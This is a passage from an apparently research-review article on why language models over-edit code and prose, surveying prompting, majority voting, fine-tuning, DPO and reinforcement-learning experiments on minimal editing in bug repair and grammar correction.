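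With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the favored side on nearly all new questions after a small part of the first pass through the data. Their ability to take the other side when instructed declined more gradually. DPO and RLHF also produced both effects. The models stopped following the instruction mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched it. Training them only to identify the matching answer restored much of the lost ability, while mostly preserving their default of choosing the favored side.

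This training involved values rather than editing, and it was far more one-sided than any normal mixture of data. But if editing works in a similar way, a model trained mainly on rewrites would first start rewriting by default, though it could still make a minimal edit on request. Instructions to preserve the text would stop working only after much more training of the same kind.

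## What changing the prompt shows

Changing the prompt doesn't change a model's weights. If adding one sentence to the prompt makes the model's edits smaller, the model could already make smaller edits and was making larger ones by default. Any over-editing that remains needs another explanation. The model's tendency to rewrite may be too strong for the instruction to overcome, or the instruction may not make clear how much change is too much.

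Neither part identifies the training stage responsible, and Bayes' rule shows why. Let x be the request with its source text, c the preservation instruction, R a rewrite and M a minimal edit. If the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, then

log [p(R | x, c) / p(M | x, c)] = log [p(R | x) / p(M | x)] + log [p(c | x, R) / p(c | x, M)]

The first term on the right is the default. The second compares how likely the instruction is to appear with a rewrite versus with a minimal edit. Pretraining alone could make this term negative, because people who ask others to keep their code presumably usually get small patches back. Supervised fine-tuning could do the same if the examples included such instructions, and so could preference training if raters marked down answers that ignored them.

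In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, preference training raised the odds of a rewrite to 1.85 to 1. If the instruction is ten times as likely to accompany a minimal edit as a rewrite, the odds fall to 0.185 to 1, and the model rewrites 16% of the time instead of 65%. The calculation would be the same if the 1.85 had come from pretraining.

### Bugs with a known fix

Zhu and colleagues tested a preservation instruction on 400 Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks with reference solutions and tests. They planted one or two bugs in each function, for instance by shifting an index by one or inverting a condition, and kept the function only if it then failed its tests. The functions average about ten lines. No fix changes more than two lines, and half change a single token.

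Both prompts asked the model to fix and complete the function. The only difference was that one added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The researchers ran both on 50 combinations of model and reasoning mode.

The instruction lowered the average excess edit distance from 0.195 to 0.131, so about two-thirds of the excess remained. If the excess were all additions, a function of average length would gain about 28 unnecessary tokens by default and 17 with the instruction. The excess fell in all 50 combinations. The pass rate rose in 40 of them, by 2.3 percentage points on average, so the repairs did not depend on the unnecessary changes. Some of those changes had probably broken working code.

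The averages conceal large differences between models.

| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, with the instruction | Share remaining | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.438 | 0.228 | 52% | +7.2 |
| Qwen3 235B 2507, no reasoning | 0.304 | 0.296 | 98% | +1.9 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.299 | 0.159 | 53% | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, high reasoning | 0.265 | 0.218 | 82% | +0.7 |
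| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 0.145 | 0.077 | 53% | +1.9 |
| GLM 5, no reasoning | 0.097 | 0.041 | 43% | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high reasoning | 0.075 | 0.059 | 79% | +1.8 |

GPT-5 made larger edits when asked to preserve the code than Claude Opus 4.7 made without that instruction. With the default prompt and no reasoning, excess editing fell from 0.278 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.151 for Sonnet 4 and 0.101 for Sonnet 4.6, but rose from 0.201 for DeepSeek V3 to 0.235 for V3.1 and 0.275 for V3.2.

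Every model should acquire a general pull toward typical code from pretraining, so that pull doesn't easily explain a sixfold difference between models' defaults. Something developers do differently must matter a great deal. Post-training is the obvious candidate, but the companies' pretraining data differ too, and these results can't separate the two.

The remaining two-thirds also depends on how the instruction is worded. Zhu and colleagues tried other versions on Qwen3-14B.

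| Instruction | Excess | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

The main instruction removed 40% of this model's excess, and the three-line limit removed 80%. The limit hints at the answer, since no fix in the benchmark needs more than two lines. But asking for the smallest possible patch gives no such hint, and it still removed more than 70%. So most of the excess that remained after the main instruction did not come from a fixed pull that prompting can't change, at least in this model.

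The plain request may also have encouraged some of the additions, because asking a model to "complete" a function can imply that something is missing. Both versions of the prompt contain the word, so the comparison is fair, but a plain request only for a fix might have produced less over-editing.

Stricter instructions don't always raise the pass rate. In *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026), models kept programs closer to the original but solved fewer problems when a complex prompt made them minimize the number of changed lines. A simpler prompt had the opposite effect. The results may differ from Zhu and colleagues' because the right fix in their benchmark is always tiny, so limiting edits doesn't prevent a model from making it. When a program needs a larger repair, the same limit can stop the model from finishing it. *Large Language Models for Programming* therefore suggests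 enforcing minimal edits only when the required change is small, although a user often doesn't know how large it will be.

Letting a model test its own work doesn't solve over-editing either. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures precision, the share of a model's edits that were necessary for the repair. GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning passed more than 76% of the unit tests, but at most 45% of their edits were necessary. Qwen3-Coder 480B passed fewer tests (70%) but had a precision of 66%. Repeated attempts and agentic debugging improved the test results without meaningfully improving precision. That makes sense, because tests can show that a program is still wrong but not that part of a patch was unnecessary.

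### Reasoning and model size

Models could be over-editing by mistake, writing the familiar version of a function before taking the user's request into account. If so, more reasoning should help, as it did when models had to copy a misspelling.

Zhu and colleagues found that, with the plain request, reasoning slightly reduced excess editing for most models, but Claude Opus 4.7 did marginally worse. Reasoning also made GPT-5.5's repairs substantially more complex, with more branches and nesting. With the preservation instruction, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed closer to the source when they reasoned, while DeepSeek V3.2 moved further from it. Models can evidently use the extra reasoning to plan a more elaborate repair as well as to recognize that a small one is enough.

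Larger models did not reliably make smaller edits. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), the pass rate generally rose with size, but excess editing in successful repairs also rose, from 0.108 in the 14-billion model to 0.127 in the 32-billion model. The preservation instruction reduced excess editing across the family.

Difficulty doesn't explain the results either. Across five leading models, shifted slice boundaries, where a program takes one element too many or too few from a list, had the highest pass rate of any bug, 87%. They also led to the largest excess, 0.353. The researchers suspect that models take such an error as a sign of deeper problems, such as missing input checks, and so treat the rest of the function as unreliable.

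### Grammar instructions remove good edits too

Experiments on grammar correction in 2023 showed that rewording the prompt could shift GPT-3's output between minimal edits and fluency edits. Davis and colleagues extended this work to open models in 2024. The results were modest, with GPT-4 scoring an F0.5 of 52.8 in 2023 on the BEA-2019 test, a standard set of English learners' sentences, when given two worked examples.

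Karpo and Chernodub use a basic prompt to ask models to fix all grammar and spelling errors in a sentence. They use a second prompt to ask for the smallest possible edits and forbid paraphrasing, stylistic changes and improvements in fluency. The second prompt raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 45.3% to 56.4% but cut its recall from 46.9% to 27.6%.

Precision and recall together determine how many edits of each kind a model makes. The table gives these counts per 100 edits in the human corrections, calculated from the published scores.

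| Model | Correct edits, basic prompt | Surplus edits, basic prompt | Correct edits, minimal-edit prompt | Surplus edits, minimal-edit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47 | 57 | 28 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 55 | 32 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51 | 38 | 31 | 13 |

The instruction removed 60 to 70% of the surplus edits, but it also removed about 40% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6's precision rose by 12.5 points, but its F0.5 fell from 56.2 to 55.8.

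The instruction seems to raise the threshold for every change, rather than only stopping the models from polishing. If it had switched off a separate habit of rewriting, most of the correct edits should have survived. The noisy-channel score behaves the same way, since a larger penalty for departing from the source also leaves more mistakes uncorrected.

Another possibility is that the annotators' corrections were not minimal. In one of the worked examples that Karpo and Chernodub took from the BEA training data, the annotator changed the verb for an act from "make" to "perform". A model told to fix only clear errors might leave that verb alone, and this would count as a miss on the benchmark. Worked examples can show the model what kinds of changes the annotators made. When the researchers added eight of them, Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 30.7% to 40.6%, recovering about half of what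 it had lost, while its precision fell by only four points.

They also tried listing what counts as an error, using 25 categories from ERRANT, the tool that classifies edits for scoring. Adding this list to the worked examples helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not the other five models. The list may not restrict a model much, since its categories include wrong adjectives, nouns and verbs, and almost any synonym swap could pass as one of those.

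### Correcting many sentences at once

Karpo and Chernodub found another way to reduce edits when they put several unrelated sentences into one request to save money. As the number of sentences per request rose from 1 to 120, the share that Qwen3-8B left untouched grew from 44% to 81%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it grew from 34% to 51%.

Again, the models made fewer good edits as well as fewer bad ones. Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 55% to 66% while its recall fell from 33% to 11%. Qwen3-8B had its best F0.5 at five sentences per request, and the three strongest models did well at 15.

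Two models behaved differently. Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed, and its precision was slightly lower at 120 sentences than at one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left somewhat more sentences unchanged, but the share it changed heavily (six or more word edits) rose from 2.7% to 4.2%.

The researchers suggest that a longer input spreads the model's attention more thinly, so only obvious errors stand out. They didn't test this by examining a model's internals. A long run of sentences copied with few changes could also encourage more copying, as repeated patterns in a prompt often do. Either way, the weights and editing rules were the same at every batch size, so training alone doesn't determine how much a model edits.

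The best result came from combining these methods. Claude Opus 4.6 helped the researchers refine the prompts by finding a frequent type of error, proposing one new rule and keeping it if the score on a development set improved. They tried about a hundred candidates per model. With a refined prompt and 15 sentences per request, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an F0.5 of 78.32 on the BEA-2019 test. The best single fine-tuned model, from Staruch and colleagues, scored 78.70, with almost identical precision.

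So a general-purpose chat model can match one trained specifically for minimal edits. But besides limiting edits, the refined prompts gave rules such as placing a comma after an introductory phrase, which is partly the annotators' convention. On an older benchmark, CoNLL-2014, the same combination scored 67.1, about three points behind the best fine-tuned model.

The same prompt can also affect models very differently. The prompt refined for Gemini 3 Flash opens by telling the model to leave the text alone when in doubt. With this prompt, Qwen3-8B's recall fell to 7%. A model that keeps over-editing after an instruction may therefore have a stronger habit of over-editing, or it may just give those words less weight.

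### When samples disagree

A model often corrects the same sentence in different ways, and *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* uses this variation to filter out unnecessary edits. The method samples eight corrections, splits each into separate edits, and counts how many samples contain each edit. It then applies only the edits whose count reaches a threshold chosen on development data.

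The table again gives correct and surplus edits for every 100 that the annotators made, calculated from the BEA-2019 results.

| Model | Correct, single answer | Surplus, single answer | Correct, after voting | Surplus, after voting | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 64 | 46 | 60 | 32 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 56 | 52 | 25 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63 | 52 | 54 | 19 | 7 |

Voting raised Qwen3-8B's F0.5 from 56.3 to 68.7. It removed about 60% of the model's surplus edits and about 15% of its correct ones. Karpo and Chernodub's instruction also removed about 60% of the model's surplus edits, but it removed 40% of the correct ones. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different prompts and different parts of BEA-2019. Still, it suggests that keeping the edits a model makes consistently separates needed edits from surplus ones better than a general request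 for caution does.

Some of the surplus was irrelevant text that Llama sometimes added after the corrected sentence, which isn't over-editing in the usual sense. Voting deletes such text because no two samples produce the same words. For Qwen3-8B, choosing the whole answer most similar to the others brought F0.5 to 66.2, so most of its gain came from avoiding odd answers. That simpler method didn't help Gemma or Llama, whose gains came from filtering individual edits.

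The researchers assume that samples agree on necessary edits and differ on fluency edits. There are few ways to repair *my brother go* and many ways to make the sentence about the gym sound better. Their data support this assumption, since edits that appeared in more samples had higher precision.

If a model makes a particular edit with probability q, all eight samples contain it with probability q⁸. That is 0.4% for an edit the model makes 50% of the time, 43% for one it makes 90% of the time, and 92% for one it makes 99% of the time. Voting can therefore remove only edits that the model already skips some of the time without any new instruction.

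Voting does not remove the changes that a model makes consistently. On a set of website texts with few errors, the best threshold for all three models was a unanimous vote, yet only 38 to 42% of the edits on which all eight samples agreed matched the annotators' corrections. Some of the rest must correct real errors that the annotators missed, but others are probably unnecessary changes that the model makes nearly every time.

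The fluency prior should produce consistent changes when one common form competes with a rare one, as with the two cities called Suzhou. A general preference for polished answers should produce more varied changes, because many different rewrites can satisfy it. But tuning also makes a model's answers less varied, as it did in Olmo 3, so a habit that began in preference training could look just as consistent. Applying the vote to each checkpoint of an open model would show whether surplus edits become more uniform as training proceeds.

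Voting also depends less on the wording of the prompt. Across ten prompts for Gemma, voting raised the average F0.5 on the BEA development set from 43.9 to 50.7 and reduced the standard deviation across prompts from 2.6 to 1.2. On JFLEG, which calls for fluent rewriting, the average score barely changed, from 57.48 to 57.54.

### Essays and the comments attached to them

The most worrying results about prompts come from Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment with 86 student essays. The students had also revised their own drafts in response to an expert's comments, so the researchers could compare their revisions with those of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

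The researchers gave the models five kinds of request: make a general revision, make "minimal" edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it. To measure how far the meaning moved, they turned each draft into a point in an embedding space, where texts with similar content lie close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

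In the general revisions, the models used 40 to 60% fewer pronouns and 57 to 90% more adjectives, while the students changed most parts of speech by less than 5%. The students' revisions aren't necessarily the right standard, since a student may ignore good advice, but that can't explain why three models from different companies all changed the essays in the same direction.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that large shifts persisted even when they asked for minimal edits. But in that condition they told the model to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which restricts only the length. A model that replaced every sentence with one of equal length would have complied, so the result can't show that models ignore instructions to preserve text.

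Claude Haiku even changed the vocabulary more under this request than in a general revision. Its average divergence from the draft was 0.57, compared with 0.48 for the general revision, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 means identical word frequencies. The students' revisions mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.3.

The grammar request is a better test, but the main experiment combined it with the expert's comments. The expert could ask for stronger evidence or clearer reasoning, which a model can't supply by fixing grammar. When the researchers left the comments out, the average shift under a grammar request fell by about two-thirds, from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini.

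Under the "minimal" request, leaving out the comments made no such difference. In a separate analysis with another embedding, the shift fell from 0.29 to 0.24 for GPT-5-mini but rose from 0.31 to 0.35 for Gemini. This fits the prompt, which asks for a rewrite with or without comments.

A small shift doesn't prove that the grammar edits were minimal. The embedding of a whole essay would hardly change if a model cut a "perhaps" or swapped in a few needless synonyms, even though the writer might care about both. The experiment shows that models stay much closer to an essay's content when the prompt doesn't invite revision, but it can't show how many words they still change unnecessarily.

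The researchers also ran a user study in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, and about half of that group used it to generate much of their text. These heavy users missed their own voice in the text but were no less satisfied with it. Compared with people who had no chatbot, they also rated their essays as less creative, and their essays were 69% more likely to take a neutral position.

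The participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot, so the heavy users may have differed from the others to begin with. All the participants were also writing new essays, not asking for corrections. Even so, a developer who trained a model on satisfaction ratings alone would see no sign that the writers had lost their voice. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that training on human approval may push models toward text that persuades most readers at the expense of what an individual writer meant.

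### Where an instruction works well

An instruction to preserve the original works best when a model can follow it completely and still do the task. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, reversing the planted bug fixes the program and leaves everything else unchanged. In grammar correction, the two aims conflict in borderline cases, because a model has to decide whether an awkward phrase is an error, and asking it to be cautious also makes it more likely to leave real mistakes uncorrected. The conflict is direct when an essay comes with an expert's comments, because a model can't add the stronger evidence a comment asks for and also leave the content alone.

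How much a model edits depends more on the request than on the kind of text. Models changed the same 86 essays very little when asked only to fix grammar, but a good deal when the prompt contained comments or asked for a rewrite. In code, a general instruction to keep the original removed 40% of Qwen3-14B's excess edits, while a line limit removed 80%. Users rarely set such a limit, which leaves the amount of change to the model, and most models change too much. This tendency could come from the web pages in pretraining, the example answers in fine-tuning or the preferences of raters, and a prompt can override it without showing which of these caused it.

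## What training models to edit less shows

A reward for small edits can stop a model from over-editing even if a reward for large ones didn't cause the problem. In the formula for ideal preference training, the reward adds a term to the log-odds the model started with, and a large enough negative term can outweigh a tendency from any source. Success alone therefore does little to distinguish the four explanations. Better evidence comes from seeing whether the model also edits less on unfamiliar material, and what happens when the reward ignores edit size.

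### Rewarding small patches

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small tuned model, to repair Python programs in which they had planted one to ten bugs. They used 4,141 training examples, then tested the model on the same kinds of bug and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping *min* with *max* or *break* with *continue*. They compared four methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning on known fixes:** the model imitates the smallest known repair.
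- **Supervised fine-tuning on its own small repairs:** the model writes eight repairs of each program, and the researchers train it on the three smallest that work.
- **DPO:** the smallest working repair wins against the largest one.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model writes 16 repairs of each program, and each receives a reward.

The reward for a working repair M is

r(M) = 0.1 − e(M)

where e(M) is the excess edit distance. A repair that fails the tests gets −0.2, which is also what a working repair gets if its excess is 0.3. In the earlier example of a 100-token function, a correct fix with 50 tokens of added safety checks had an excess of 0.33. It would get −0.23, slightly less than a repair that doesn't work.

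Training then makes repairs with above-average rewards for their group of 16 more likely. If all 16 work, the constant 0.1 cancels out and their rewards differ only by edit size.

The table shows the results on new kinds of bug. The researchers also repeated the comparison with exactly one bug per program in both training and testing, and they report the untrained model's figures only for that version.

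| Training | Pass rate, main test | Excess, main test | Pass rate, one-bug test | Excess, one-bug test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| Fine-tuning on known fixes | 45.8% | −0.008 | 39.0% | −0.001 |
| Fine-tuning on its own small repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | 75.8% | 0.061 |
| DPO | 78.7% | 0.092 | 64.0% | 0.013 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | 75.3% | 0.024 |

After fine-tuning on known fixes, the model repaired familiar kinds of bug with a pass rate of 93.2% and an excess of just 0.002. On new kinds, the pass rate fell by half, and the excess stayed tiny only because the average leaves out failed repairs. The model had apparently learned to reverse particular bugs. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test, also fell from 32.6% to 17.7%.

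If poor training examples cause over-editing, better ones should reduce it. Fine-tuning the model on its own small repairs removed only about a third of the excess editing in the one-bug test, without hurting the pass rate. Reinforcement learning removed 73%. This is weak evidence against the training-examples explanation, because adding a few thousand examples at the end of training can't show how the model would edit if it had learned from different examples from the start. The researchers also didn't tune either method thoroughly.

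DPO is an ordinary preference-training method, and here it trained the model to edit less. In the one-bug test it removed 85% of the excess editing, but the pass rate fell by more than ten points. In the main test the pass rate held up, but the excess was 0.092 on new kinds of bug, compared with 0.021 on familiar ones. Preference training can evidently make edits smaller or larger, depending on which answers are preferred in the training pairs. The experiment doesn't show whether the pairs developers use for chat models usually favour smaller or larger edits.

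With reinforcement learning, the excess was almost the same on new kinds of bug (0.050) as on familiar ones (0.046). The LiveCodeBench score rose by 0.6 points. The larger number of samples doesn't explain the advantage over DPO, since training with eight repairs per program gave an excess of 0.030 and a pass rate of 76.3%.

If the pull came from pretraining, we would expect more of it to return on unfamiliar material. New bugs in similar Python programs are fairly familiar, so the test on real bugs in Java projects is more demanding. In that test, reinforcement learning reduced excess editing from 0.114 to 0.060 (47%) in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.105 to 0.074 (30%) in a 14-billion-parameter model. These reductions show that the restraint carries over to another language, at least in part. But the models fixed at most 15% of the Java bugs, so the averages cover few repairs.

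### When the reward ignores edit size

Zhu and colleagues also trained a version of the model with a reward for correctness alone. Its excess in the main test was 0.189, nearly four times that of the version trained with the full reward. We can't tell whether the correctness reward increased over-editing or merely failed to remove it, because they don't report the untrained model's excess on the same test. Its figure of 0.089 comes from the easier one-bug test, so we can't use it to conclude that the reward doubled the excess.

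Two results suggest that the untrained model's excess in the main test was much closer to 0.189. Training with the full reward but only very limited changes to the weights still left an excess of 0.166, and the untrained model's was presumably at least as high. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on the model's own repairs both left about twice as much excess in the main test as in the one-bug test, and applying their ratios to the untrained model gives 0.16 to 0.19. This estimate is crude, especially since the ratio for DPO was about seven, but it suggests that rewarding correctness mostly left the habit unchanged.

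We would expect this, since working repairs of any size get the same reward. Size affects the average reward only if large repairs pass the tests more or less often than small ones. Training a coding model only to pass tests could therefore preserve over-editing that began at an earlier stage.

Rewarding only small edits gave an excess of 0.070 and a pass rate of 77.5%, higher than the 73.5% from rewarding only correctness. The researchers attribute this to the task, in which the correct repair is always a small edit.

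The researchers tried a reward that also penalized cognitive complexity, a measure of how many branches and how much nesting a program contains. But the excess rose to 0.151, and the model's repairs added about four times as much complexity as those of the model trained with the simpler reward. The researchers think the measure is too coarse for such small bugs.

### A preference or a skill

To find out how much of the model has to change, Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The rank limits how complex the changes made by the added weights can be. At rank 1, the pass rate was 73.8% and the excess was 0.166. At rank 16, the pass rate was 80.5% and the excess was 0.087. Higher ranks didn't improve the pass rate, but the excess kept falling and reached 0.051 at rank 64, the same as when all the weights were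 trained.

They conclude that minimal editing is "largely a learnable preference rather than a new coding skill". They reason that a small adapter can hardly teach a model to program, so it must mainly change which repair the model chooses. Prompting results support this view, since many models made much smaller edits when the prompt asked for them.

However, "preference" here means a tendency of the model, which it didn't necessarily learn from preference training. A small adapter could change a habit from pretraining just as well as one from preference training. In the figures, edit size also needed a higher rank than the pass rate did, so making small edits wasn't the easiest thing for the model to learn.

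Models may prefer their own way of writing code. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) found in *CROCODIL* that models make more and larger edits to another model's code than to their own. Training with a two-part reward reduced this tendency. The code a model writes consists of choices that were probable under that model, while another model's code contains more that it would have written differently. The result therefore fits the idea that over-editing replaces improbable text with probable text. But tuning also shapes these probabilities, so the finding doesn't show that pretraining alone is responsible.

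### Removing surplus corrections without missing errors

In grammar correction, asking for minimal edits removed many good corrections along with the bad ones. Tian, Zhou and Lan (2026) found in *CSRP* that reinforcement learning can avoid most of this loss, using a 4-billion-parameter model for Chinese. They continued its pretraining on 5.9 million samples, about a fifth of them for correction, and fine-tuned it on corrections with written reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on how efficiently the model edits.

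Let S be the source, P the model's answer, G the human correction and d the number of changes between two versions. The reward uses two measures:

improvement = (d(S, G) − d(P, G)) / d(S, G)

efficiency = (d(S, G) − d(P, G)) / d(S, P)

A nearly perfect correction scores 10 points, and a partial improvement scores 2 + 5 × improvement × efficiency. An answer scores −3 if it is no closer to the human correction than the source was. If the source has no errors, the model scores 2 for returning it unchanged and −2 for any edit.

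The table applies this to the earlier sentence, *Every weekend my brother go to the gym for stay healthy*, counting changes in words.

| Model's answer | Improvement | Efficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| … my brother goes to the gym to stay healthy | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| … my brother goes to the gym for stay healthy | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| … my brother goes to the gym to stay fit | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.8 |
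| … my brother goes to the gym to keep fit | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| The source, unchanged | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The model is penalized less for missing one of the two errors than for fixing both and replacing a correct word. But leaving both errors scores −3, so to do well the model has to learn which edits are necessary rather than simply make fewer.

Precision rose from 48.7% to 57.2% on a grammar test and from 58.9% to 66.2% on a spelling test, while recall fell by only 0.2 and 0.7 points. In both tests, surplus edits fell from about 38 to 27 for every 100 edits in the human corrections.

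Part of the improvement on the grammar test came from extra training sentences. When Tian and colleagues used the same sentences for supervised fine-tuning, precision reached 52.2%, so the reward accounts for about 5 of the 8.4 points.

They blame the original over-correction on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to give the example answers a high likelihood. They think this encourages it to change sentences towards more probable wording. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because the reward also added an explicit penalty for surplus edits. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on known fixes with the same kind of objective and found almost no excess edits, so the objective alone doesn't make a model over-edit.

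The extra pretraining also reduced over-editing, as more pretraining did for the Chinese spelling models. Precision was 48.7%, compared with 42.1% when all the correction data went into supervised fine-tuning, and recall was slightly higher.

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction*, used a simpler reward for Chinese, without measuring edit size. A correct answer earns a reward, and the largest reward is for returning an error-free sentence unchanged. Before this training, they had fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in two ways, either to answer directly or to reason first. These are the results on a test set from a different source than the data for reinforcement learning:

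| Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, direct answers | 64.0% | 43.0% |
| Fine-tuning, with reasoning | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| With reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 62.0% | 47.9% |

Training the model on examples of reasoning written by two other models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1, lowered its precision by 16 points before any reward was introduced. DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of only 19% on this test, which Li and colleagues attribute to its tendency to rewrite whole sentences. Its examples may have passed on some of that tendency, as the training-examples explanation would predict, but the experiment can't separate the influence of these two models from the effect of reasoning itself.

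Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the lost precision and also raised recall. Some of that precision may have been lost because the researchers had removed all error-free sentences from the first stage of fine-tuning.

### Examples that need no correction

According to Karpo and Chernodub, Staruch and colleagues gradually raised the share of unedited examples during fine-tuning, whereas older systems often filtered such sentences out. Gemma 2 9B trained this way had a precision of 79.9% and a recall of 68.9% on the BEA-2019 test, compared with 74.9% and 71.4% when trained with data augmentation instead. For every 100 edits in the human corrections, the model made 69 correct edits and 17 surplus ones with the gradual schedule, and 71 correct edits and 24 surplus ones with data augmentation.

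On the older CoNLL-2014 test, the schedule raised precision by 1.9 points but lowered recall by 4.7, leaving F0.5 nearly unchanged. On JFLEG, which requires fluent rewriting, it lowered the score by 0.8 points.

These results support the training-examples explanation more directly than the reward experiments do, because the model learned only by imitating examples. But the comparison with the augmented version doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule, and a model that only corrects grammar doesn't have to choose between correcting and rewriting the way a chat model does.

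Preference training has also made models edit less when correcting grammar. According to Karpo and Chernodub, Liang and colleagues used Edit-Wise Preference Optimization in 2025 to bring Llama 2 and Mistral models closer to making minimal edits.

### When the reward considers only the finished text

An experiment with online arguments shows how a reward that ignores the source text can cause over-editing. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to make arguments more appropriate, for instance less hostile or easier to understand. They counted an edit as human-like if it preserved the sentence's meaning, didn't make the grammar worse and followed a pattern of deletions and additions common in human revisions.

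One version of the reward was based only on how appropriate the finished argument was. The full reward also included the share of human-like edits, and it measured the argument's appropriateness after applying only those edits.

| Training | Human-like edits | Similarity to the original | Arguments made appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 0.71 | 40% |
| Reward for appropriateness only | 32% | 0.33 | 90% |
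| Full reward | 67% | 0.74 | 42% |

The first reward didn't compare the new text with the source, and the model learned to write acceptable arguments that had much less in common with the originals. The preference-training explanation proposes this mechanism, and here changing the reward was enough to turn it on or off in the same model.

The experiment still can't show that ordinary preference training has this effect. The reward came from a classifier trained to recognize inappropriate arguments, not from general judgments of helpfulness, and some arguments probably needed large changes. Restraint also limited how well the model did the task. The full reward made few additional arguments appropriate, whereas in code, small edits and working repairs went together.

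Ziegenbein and colleagues therefore had the fully trained model revise its own output repeatedly. After 11 rounds, about 66% of the arguments counted as appropriate, but similarity to the originals had fallen to about 0.50. The individual edits still mostly preserved the meaning of each sentence, but their effects accumulated. The researchers say the text drifted towards a generic kind of appropriateness at the expense of the writer's intent.

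Three native English speakers then compared revisions of 100 arguments for overall quality. The version after 11 rounds ranked first in 82% of comparisons, and the version after one round in 9%. The raters usually ranked an older system last even though its rewrites were less similar to the originals, so they weren't just rewarding change. But they clearly preferred more heavily revised text when it was well written. If a developer used these judgments as preference pairs, the model would learn to keep revising, even though its earlier training had rewarded restraint.

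## Whether over-editing is part of a general habit of adding

GPT-5.4's repair of the one-line bug consisted almost entirely of additions. Perhaps models over-edit because they tend to supply more than people ask for, whatever the task. Or they may replace the source with their own default, roughly what they would have written from scratch. Either tendency would make a short, plain function longer. But if the source is already longer or more elaborate than the model's default, a habit of adding would make it longer still, while a pull toward the default would make it shorter.

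### What heavily over-edited code contains

Zhu and colleagues classified the most extreme cases from their code experiments. Five leading models each repaired 2,000 buggy programs, and 530 of the repairs passed the tests with an excess edit distance of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 labeled these repairs without seeing which model had written them, and it could give one repair several labels:

- 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks.
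- 63.2% solved the task again instead of patching the function.
- 34.7% changed outputs or side effects.
- 23.6% added features, such as more elaborate plots.

For example, DeepSeek V3.2 had to correct a sample count and an index in a plotting function. It built a new figure with scatter points, extra lines, a legend and a grid. Another program saved CPU measurements as one record per line. GPT-5.5 changed it to save a single JSON array, which could break any other program that reads the file.

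Checks and features are additions, but solving the task again replaces code that mostly worked. Whether adding checks or solving the task again is more common depends on the model. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs, and by calculation about 81% of those added checks and 54% solved the task again. Of the other four models' repairs, 53.0% added checks and 69.7% solved the task again.

The researchers also had GPT-5.5 label all 8,195 repairs that passed, including the 530 a second time.

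| Excess edit distance | Repairs | Added checks or fallbacks | Solved the task again | Added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 2,644 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Up to 0.1 | 1,432 | 13.8% | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 2,083 | 34.4% | 11.4% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1,506 | 49.1% | 37.1% | 24.5% |
| 0.5 or more | 530 | 67.5% | 66.8% | 23.2% |

In small over-edits, added checks are several times as common as rewrites, and only in the largest over-edits are rewrites about as common. This is partly because solving a task again almost always changes many tokens. Still, a typical moderate over-edit looks more like adding than replacing.

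Zhu and colleagues think models respond as if someone had asked for robust code. If they are right, the extra checks are sensible for that request, but this doesn't explain where the models learned to respond that way.

### Whether such additions are typical of code

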